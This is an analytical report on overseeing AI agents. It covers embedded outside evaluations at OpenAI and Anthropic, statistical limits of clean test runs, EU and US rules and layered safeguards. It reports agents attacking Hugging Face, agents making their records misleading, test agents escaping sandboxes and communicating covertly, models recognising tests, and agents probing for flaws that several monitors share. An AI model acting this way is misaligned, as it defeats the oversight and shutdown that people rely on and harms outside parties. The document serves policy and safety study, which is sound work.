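One person could cover only part of the system in three weeks. METR's account doesn't mention any assessment of how people pass on an alarm and decide what to do about it. At OpenAI that summer, the response failed at this stage. The exercise also didn't measure how often Anthropic's agents misbehave, because Rein was testing the monitors with his own attacks.

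#### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also an embedded assessment. They had planned two days on site, but stayed for six after asking for more transcripts and for explanations of how OpenAI had put the data together. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, and the review used roughly $400,000 worth of model time.

METR and Redwood estimated that the transcripts left out about 10 per cent of the agents' activity, mostly because machines had been reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they did. The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

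The outside testers could not query the model involved. They had concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that one of the main motives for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Testing this explanation would have required running the model again with, for example, a scorer whose workings the model already knew, to see whether it still attacked. The testers could describe in some detail what the agents wrote and did, but they had less evidence of why the agents did it or of what the model would do in other circumstances.

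According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a full investigation should allow investigators to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

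#### A separate test of OpenAI's monitors

From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The test became public only on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and use their users' full permissions.

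OpenAI told the outside testers that it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. With continuous access, testers could check such claims routinely. Outsiders have examined agent monitoring at two leading developers and found previously unknown flaws both times, so other developers should probably expect the same.

### Have the companies kept their September promises?

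On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, who may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that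 Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

Only METR has this access so far. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

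OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.
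- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects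 to deepen these relationships.

The restriction on conversations could keep an evaluator from learning about a problem. In June, OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing, but its leaders didn't know. An evaluator who could talk only to people on a list might have heard the leaders' account instead of the responders'. An employee is also less likely to admit a problem to an outsider if the company has to know about the conversation first.

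| | Recommendation by Charnock and colleagues | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | The same as comparable internal staff | Roughly that, with three exclusions | Some of the same resources, depending on the task |
| Staff | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved employees; others on request; no Slack |
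| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, as promised in September | Four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto its findings | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic has therefore largely kept its promise, but with only one evaluator, and much of what is known about the terms comes from Anthropic. METR has since published reviews, on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed earlier reports without employee-like access, so the new reviews don't by themselves show what that access adds.

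OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of employee-level access. He thinks it may well satisfy the weaker commitment that OpenAI cites, which it made under September's White House accord. The programme is still an advance on testing finished models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will follow models through training, evaluation and internal use.

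### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and nothing goes wrong. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The tester can then look for the failure rate that would make this chance only 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make a clean series even less likely, so this is the 95 per cent upper bound. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

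upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 7% | 68 a day |
| 122 | 2.5% | 25 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

If all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the agents could therefore still have failed about once in 40 runs. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions had only 44 runs between them, an average of nine each, so their clean record is even weaker evidence. The upper bound on their combined failure rate is 7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, or about 3 per cent, so the clean record doesn't show that the five models were any safer than it was.

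The formula is valid only if the runs are independent. A tester who repeats one task 122 times learns a lot about that task but little about others. Runs can also influence one another, as some of AISI's did.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. OpenAI's model was in some cases over 100 times less prone to attack infrastructure in the ChatGPT setup than in the original test. A tester who had tried only the ChatGPT setup could have underestimated the risk in other setups. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound for the ChatGPT setup would be 0.1 per cent, but a rate 100 times that bound in another setup would mean a failure in one run in ten.

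Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 2 per cent of the time early in one phase of training and over 20 per cent later. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 12 of 122 clean runs are then evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 2.5 per cent to about 25 per cent. The tester may not know this has happened, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

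A test can also miss what it was designed to find. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", although the model had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Employee-like access reduces some of these problems because evaluators can study real work. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen records of a company's agents at work and found no failures, the 0.1 per cent bound would apply to actual use over that period. The agents would also have had less reason to think they were in a test. The evaluators would still have to recognise any failures, and the records would have to be complete. At OpenAI, about a tenth of the activity was missing from the records.

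The formula doesn't apply to attacks on safeguards, because an attacker looks for the weakest point instead of choosing one at random. If Rein had found nothing at Anthropic, that would have shown only that one skilled person with good access couldn't defeat part of the system in three weeks. A report of such a test therefore needs to state how long the testers had, what they knew and which methods they tried.

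### Objections to outside testing

#### The developer chooses the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts quoted by CNA see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. A tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, even if the developer pays nothing. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Charnock and colleagues would also have evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between assessments and wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. They would ban payments that depend on the findings.

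METR's experience is mildly reassuring. It published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR also reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it easier to walk away from a bad agreement. But these rules and funds don't stop a developer from passing over a tester it expects to be hostile, and outsiders wouldn't know that it had done so.

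Government testers avoid some of this pressure because they don't rely on developers for their income, but their access can depend on politics. CNA reports that on 11 October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AISI early access to models for safety testing. The block had applied even to developers that wanted AISI to test their models, and a future administration could restore it.

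#### Trade secrets and redactions

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But judging a risk may require the same information. For example, an evaluator may be unable to explain why a model misbehaves without describing how the company trained it.

Companies can limit the danger by keeping documents and devices on site, as OpenAI did in the summer. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who agree to wait before joining a competitor may be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to join one immediately.

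Redactions are harder to judge from outside, since a company could use them to hide embarrassing findings as well as secrets. The paper proposes that developers be allowed to remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that evaluators state whether the missing material affects their conclusions. METR did this in its Frontier Risk Report, stating that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

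The summer assessments at OpenAI had weaker terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. For the test of its monitors, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, so readers know that the monitors had flaws, but not how the evaluators judged the system as a whole.

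Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication altogether. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would make every favourable report less convincing. If a company allowed seven good reports to be published and blocked three bad ones, the public would see seven assessments and no problems. To limit the damage, Charnock and colleagues would require the company to disclose that each assessment took place.

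#### Too few qualified people

A small team of outside testers can be useful if its reports make clear what it didn't examine. One person found important flaws at Anthropic in three weeks. METR's team of six will still leave much of the company unexamined. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and observes that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

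The shortage of qualified assessors also concentrates the work in a few organizations. METR is now embedded at Anthropic, has two assessments to carry out at OpenAI and investigates incidents for both. If its methods miss a type of problem, both companies' reviews may miss it. OpenAI's use of four assessors reduces this risk, even though each has a narrow task. Standard contracts would save time, but increasing the number of people who can do the work will take longer.

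#### Testers can have accidents too

Outside testing creates another place where something can go wrong. AISI's agents attacked outsiders from its own test machines, and the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's break-ins came from an outside firm. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A tester holding a more valuable key, such as one for an unreleased model without filters, would be a more attractive target.

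Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the company has resumed them with new requirements for the organisations that run high-risk tests. Developers can reasonably expect testers to meet the same isolation and monitoring standards as developers do. Testing on the developer's premises removes the need to send keys or models elsewhere, but it relies on the developer's own sandboxes, and OpenAI's failed in July.

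## What do laws and public commitments require?

As of early December 2026, the binding rules mainly require developers of the largest AI models to assess their risks, publish a plan and report grave incidents. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether and how to isolate an agent, limit its permissions or shut it down. Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators voluntarily, and no American law will require any AI developer to hire an independent auditor before 2028. The European Union has more detailed rules on human oversight but has postponed them.

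### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems separately from the models inside them, and the strictest duties for systems depend on their purpose. A system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid safely, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. An agent that ranks job candidates is therefore high-risk, but the dental agent almost certainly isn't, even if it can read its owner's entire mailbox.

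Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use a system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case, but perhaps not for the Claude break-in that went unnoticed from January to August 2026.

Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A company that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article sets no time limit for stopping the system and doesn't mention tasks that one agent has passed to another.

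The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 mainly covers attacks on the AI system. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by tampering with its training data. In the incidents of 2026, the agents were the attackers, and the article doesn't require a sandbox to protect other people from them.

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. Under that law, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

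### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The heaviest ones concern models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
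- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

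"Adequate" could mean many things, so the EU also has a code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to comply. The code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must always assess, and sandboxes among the protections against a model copying itself out. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They must also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote the code. Developers are exempt from this last requirement in some cases, for instance if they have searched in good time and found nobody qualified.

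Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, and the Act doesn't require the evaluators to be outsiders. The code's wording also doesn't guarantee evaluators the access to a developer's live monitors and staff that they get in an embedded assessment.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state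 regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence that the state can check. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait. This approach is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which safeguards work best, but the state learns only what the law makes companies report.

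SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law gives developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, which the attack did not. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The only other category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents did make their records misleading, so a lawyer could argue either way. OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it discovered it, but a less open company might have decided that the law did not require a report.

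New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours of establishing that they occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

#### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028, large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Particle News reports that the bill gave developers 72 hours to report critical incidents to the state's emergency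 agency and attorney general.

The auditors will check whether a company meets its own standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says these standards must address catastrophic risks, including a model causing mass casualties or property damage by escaping its developer's control. But a company that promises little will find it easier to pass, and existing policies promise little about outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". An auditor could hardly find a breach of either. The audits will be more useful where a company has made a specific promise, such as pausing an agent within an hour of an alarm.

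### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws about outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The laws give California a way to identify qualified auditors, but they don't require developers of advanced models to hire one.

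On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to put both laws into effect faster and to study an emergency shutoff. The order didn't require companies to build such a "kill switch", as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

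The resulting report came out on 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how its proposed shutdown power would work:

1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model.
2. They could then order the developer to halt the model at once, using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
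3. The developer would have to obey immediately, but could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
4. The state would withdraw the order when the danger had passed, and its emergency office would investigate.

CalMatters reports that the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. OpenAI did want to stop its agents, but on 29 July it was still finding a version it had missed. A state order would not have helped it find that version sooner. The report's recommendation that developers demonstrate they can shut down their models would have been more useful, provided the demonstration covered every copy and delegated task.

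The state also has to hear about an emergency in time to act. The report proposes shortening California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a notice sent on the fifteenth day would have arrived on 4 August, six days after the last version was shut off. With a 48-hour deadline, the notice would have been due on 22 July, a week before the shutdown.

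*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a proposal for mandatory independent checks of AI models throughout training, development and deployment, including models that a company uses only internally. The state would license auditors and might also assign them to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. If the state assigned auditors, companies could no longer avoid those they expected to be critical.

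All of this needs legislation. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for bills that four lawmakers had drafted. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on independent verification and "real shutdown authority". Legislative expert Chris Micheli says in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that unfinished bills from the last session have lapsed and that he expects lawmakers to take up AI in January at the earliest.

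### The White House accord

At federal level, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four promises at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
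- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking fits the events of 2026 better than anything in SB 53, and it explicitly covers training. But the accord leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they work with. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way of testing. None of the four promises commits the companies to publishing the auditors' findings or reporting incidents to a government.

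Signatories face no formal penalty for breaking the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that lied to customers about its audits might still face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but one that quietly did a poor job would probably face only criticism. The signatories accept that turning the promises into law may make sense later.

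Other federal safety rules for AI developers are voluntary too, including the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October and NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework. That framework lists the ability to shut a system down among practical approaches to safety, according to the National Law Review. The government also has a framework for testing new models, which it reviewed with companies in August but did not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in Fortune (2026) that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology.

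The government can still force a product off the market. Fortune reports that in June it effectively did this to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing their release. But the intervention relied on trade law, with no published safety standard that another developer could follow. Mythos 5 still took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, after the intervention.

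### The rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Binding" means in force and compulsory.

| Safeguard | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | US states | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and security | Resistance to outside attack: not yet in force | Adequate cybersecurity: binding. Sandboxes, under the code: voluntary | A published plan for securing weights: binding in California | Controls to prevent unintended hacking: voluntary |
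| Permissions | No specific rule | No specific rule for agents | No specific rule | No specific promise |
| Monitoring and records | Automatic logs, kept for six months: not yet in force | Records of serious incidents: binding | Summaries of risks from internal use: binding in California | Monitoring, and a team to check it: voluntary |
| Ability to stop | A stop button or similar: not yet in force | No specific rule | No specific rule; California's proposal needs legislation | No specific promise |
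| External testing | An outside assessor for some systems only: not yet in force | Evaluation: binding. Outside evaluators, under the code: voluntary | Annual audits in Illinois: not yet in force | An outside auditor or evaluator: voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Reports to national authorities: not yet in force | Reports to the AI Office: binding | California, 15 days: binding. New York and Illinois, 72 hours: not yet in force | No specific promise |

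### What no rule requires

The most obvious gap in these rules is that none requires a developer to give an agent only the access its task needs, although security agencies agree on this principle, known as least privilege. Data-protection law fills part of the gap because it requires companies to secure personal data whether a person or an agent is reading it. It doesn't help when an agent has too much access to software or payments.

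No rule in force requires a shutdown drill either. Even after Article 14 takes effect, it will cover only high-risk systems, and most coding and office agents are not on the high-risk list. The rules also don't expressly require a developer to keep its monitors out of an agent's reach, or to have someone outside the project team decide whether to continue after an alarm.

The gaps are widest for systems that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Its duty to assess systemic risks does extend to a model's development, but a developer that never offered a model in Europe could argue that it never had this duty. California law covers internal use directly, but mainly requires companies to describe how they manage it. The accord also covers training, but has no means of enforcement.

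No specific rule required OpenAI that summer to isolate its sandboxes from one another, to pause the run when responders understood the alert of 27 June, or to confirm that every version had stopped. If OpenAI had promised any of these steps in its published plan, SB 53 would have required the company to take them. Otherwise, the law applies mainly after harm has occurred. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't specify which precautions their engineers should take.

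A good argument against writing every safeguard into law is that technical rules go out of date quickly. The National Law Review suggests that regulators instead prohibit certain conduct, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment or misleading its supervisors, and require each firm to show how it prevents this. Developers could then choose between an air gap and an allowlist. The Review also suggests that firms name a senior person who is responsible for each highly autonomous system and can pause it, as American brokers already do for automated trading. Some more specific requirements are unlikely to go out of date. Whatever the technology, a developer should be able to show that its stop command works and that it keeps logs for longer than an incident can go unnoticed.

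### Is existing law enough?

According to CNA, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Days later, the scientists who called for air gaps argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough.

Virkkunen and the scientists could both be right, since she was talking about a binding law and they were talking about promises. The Act gives the Commission more power than any American regulator has under the state laws or the accord. The Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate the model and impose large fines. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is also broad enough for the Commission to insist on better sandboxes or monitors without a new law.

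But Virkkunen's claim depends on how the Commission uses these powers, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months. The Act's application is least certain for developers' internal tests of unreleased models, where the worst incident of 2026 happened. The case for relying on promises is even weaker because, although the accord contains roughly the right ones about monitoring and hacking, outsiders have no right to see whether the companies keep them.

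Yann LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Even if he is right, voluntary rules wouldn't necessarily be enough. Governments regulate the engineering of aircraft and power stations because ordinary mistakes can hurt people who had no say in the design. Hugging Face similarly had no say in how OpenAI built its sandboxes.

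## Do the safeguards add up, and will they hold as systems grow more capable?

A developer could adopt every safeguard that security agencies recommend and still lose control of an agent, because the safeguards depend on one another. A single fault can disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A developer that adds more safeguards without looking for such faults may gain very little protection.

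### What fails when one safeguard is missing

A gateway that inspects an agent's traffic works only if all of that traffic passes through it. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it, and a shutdown works only if no copy of the agent is running elsewhere. Outside testers who review past activity need reliable records. The table shows what happens if a developer leaves out one safeguard and keeps the rest.

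| Safeguard left out | What fails with it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The monitored gateway, because traffic can go around it; shutdown, if the agent has started a copy elsewhere | Permission checks at each service; logs on separate machines |
| Least privilege | Anything the agent can now change, perhaps including firewall rules, monitors, logs and the stop command | Physical barriers; the records of outside systems |
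| Monitoring | Automatic shutdown, which has no trigger; holds on payments, because nobody uses the extra time | Isolation, permissions and caps |
| Trustworthy logs | Investigations, checks that a shutdown worked, and outside reviews of past activity | Live blocking, caps, and tests in which outsiders attack the safeguards |
| Shutdown | Monitoring, which can then only record the harm | Limits that the operator set in advance |
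| Outside testing | Nothing at first, but flaws that staff overlook stay in place | Everything else, as well or as badly as before |

Some safeguards that look separate share a single point of failure. If the same computer runs the firewall, stores the logs and receives the stop command, an agent with administrator access to it can defeat all three. Outside testing is the easiest safeguard to cut because ending it causes no immediate failure.

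A well-designed safeguard can also make up for another's failure. When a configuration error let an OpenAI model in training reach the internet in September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In June, OpenAI's staff had received an alert but let the run continue.

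### The arithmetic of layers

Safety specialists often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends layered protections for the advanced systems that AI companies use internally.

Suppose a sandbox, a permission limit and a monitor each fail to stop one harmful action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 1 in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

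Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause is present in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 100. Each safeguard's other failures, 9 in 100, are still unrelated. The share of harmful actions that get through is then about:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1 in 93

The protection is almost 11 times weaker than before, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are independent of the others. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements. The failure rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

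| Arrangement | All failures unrelated | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| Four safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 5 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 39 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, and even a hundred would let through 1 harmful action in 100. The developer would do better to keep three safeguards and look for the weakness they share. Reducing shared failures from a tenth of each safeguard's failures to a hundredth would cut the rate of harmful actions getting through from 1 in 93 to 1 in 508.

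Tests can show how often two safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks, of which 100 get past the sandbox and 100 get past the monitor. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 40 do, the safeguards probably share a weakness, and testers can look for it in the records of those 40 attacks.

#### Where shared causes come from

One mistaken belief can disable several safeguards. In the tests where Claude broke into real companies, Anthropic and Irregular both thought the machines had no internet connection. This probably explains why nobody checked every route out or watched the logs. The prompt also told the model that it was in a simulation, so it had less reason to be careful.

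OpenAI's monitoring had a gap for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all its training and testing with tools. The July cyber tests were among the unmonitored work and also ran without the usual filters, so the sandbox was almost the only barrier.

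Different safeguards can also contain the same software. While testing its defences during the autumn pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) lists Envoy, a network gateway many companies use, among the software that uses Brotli. If a developer's gateway and log server both contained the flawed version, the same attack might work on both.

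### Why a searching agent is worse than a random fault

If two machines break down randomly and independently, engineers can estimate how often both will be broken at once, which is usually rare. Safeguards may fail together more often when an agent wants to get past them, because it can try one route after another until it finds one that gets through them all. It can also learn from its failures and concentrate on the weaknesses that the safeguards share.

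How much this matters depends on how people respond to failed attempts. If the three safeguards above fail independently and an alarm from the monitor blocks the action, the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through unnoticed on each attempt and a 90 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent can try again.

- If staff stop the agent at the first alarm, its chance of getting through before that is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9), or about 1 in 900. Being able to try again has gained it very little.
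- If nobody acts on alarms and they block nothing, only the sandbox and the permission limit remain. Each attempt then has a 1 in 100 chance, and the agent has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

Stopping after an early alarm can therefore be more useful than adding another layer of technology. But the calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to detect every attempt. An agent that worked out which attempts the monitor misses would make only those, and hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries would work this out faster.

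#### Which safeguards weaken first

As agents get better at finding flaws, each software barrier is likely to fail more often unless its developers improve it at the same pace. In the table, doubling each safeguard's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 makes it eight times as likely that they all fail together, if failures are unrelated. If a tenth of failures are shared, the risk rises only about two and a half times, but it is much higher to begin with.

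OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is for safeguards to keep up with AI systems. Even after it rebuilt its training systems without internet access, its own test agents escaped the virtual machines meant to hold them and found a covert way to communicate with each other, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for such collaboration. It was much better to find the flaws in testing than in an attack, but they show that a newly strengthened sandbox may still need work.

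Physical barriers such as a missing cable are less exposed to this problem. Human review benefits little from advances in AI unless reviewers have better tools, and the systems they review become harder to understand.

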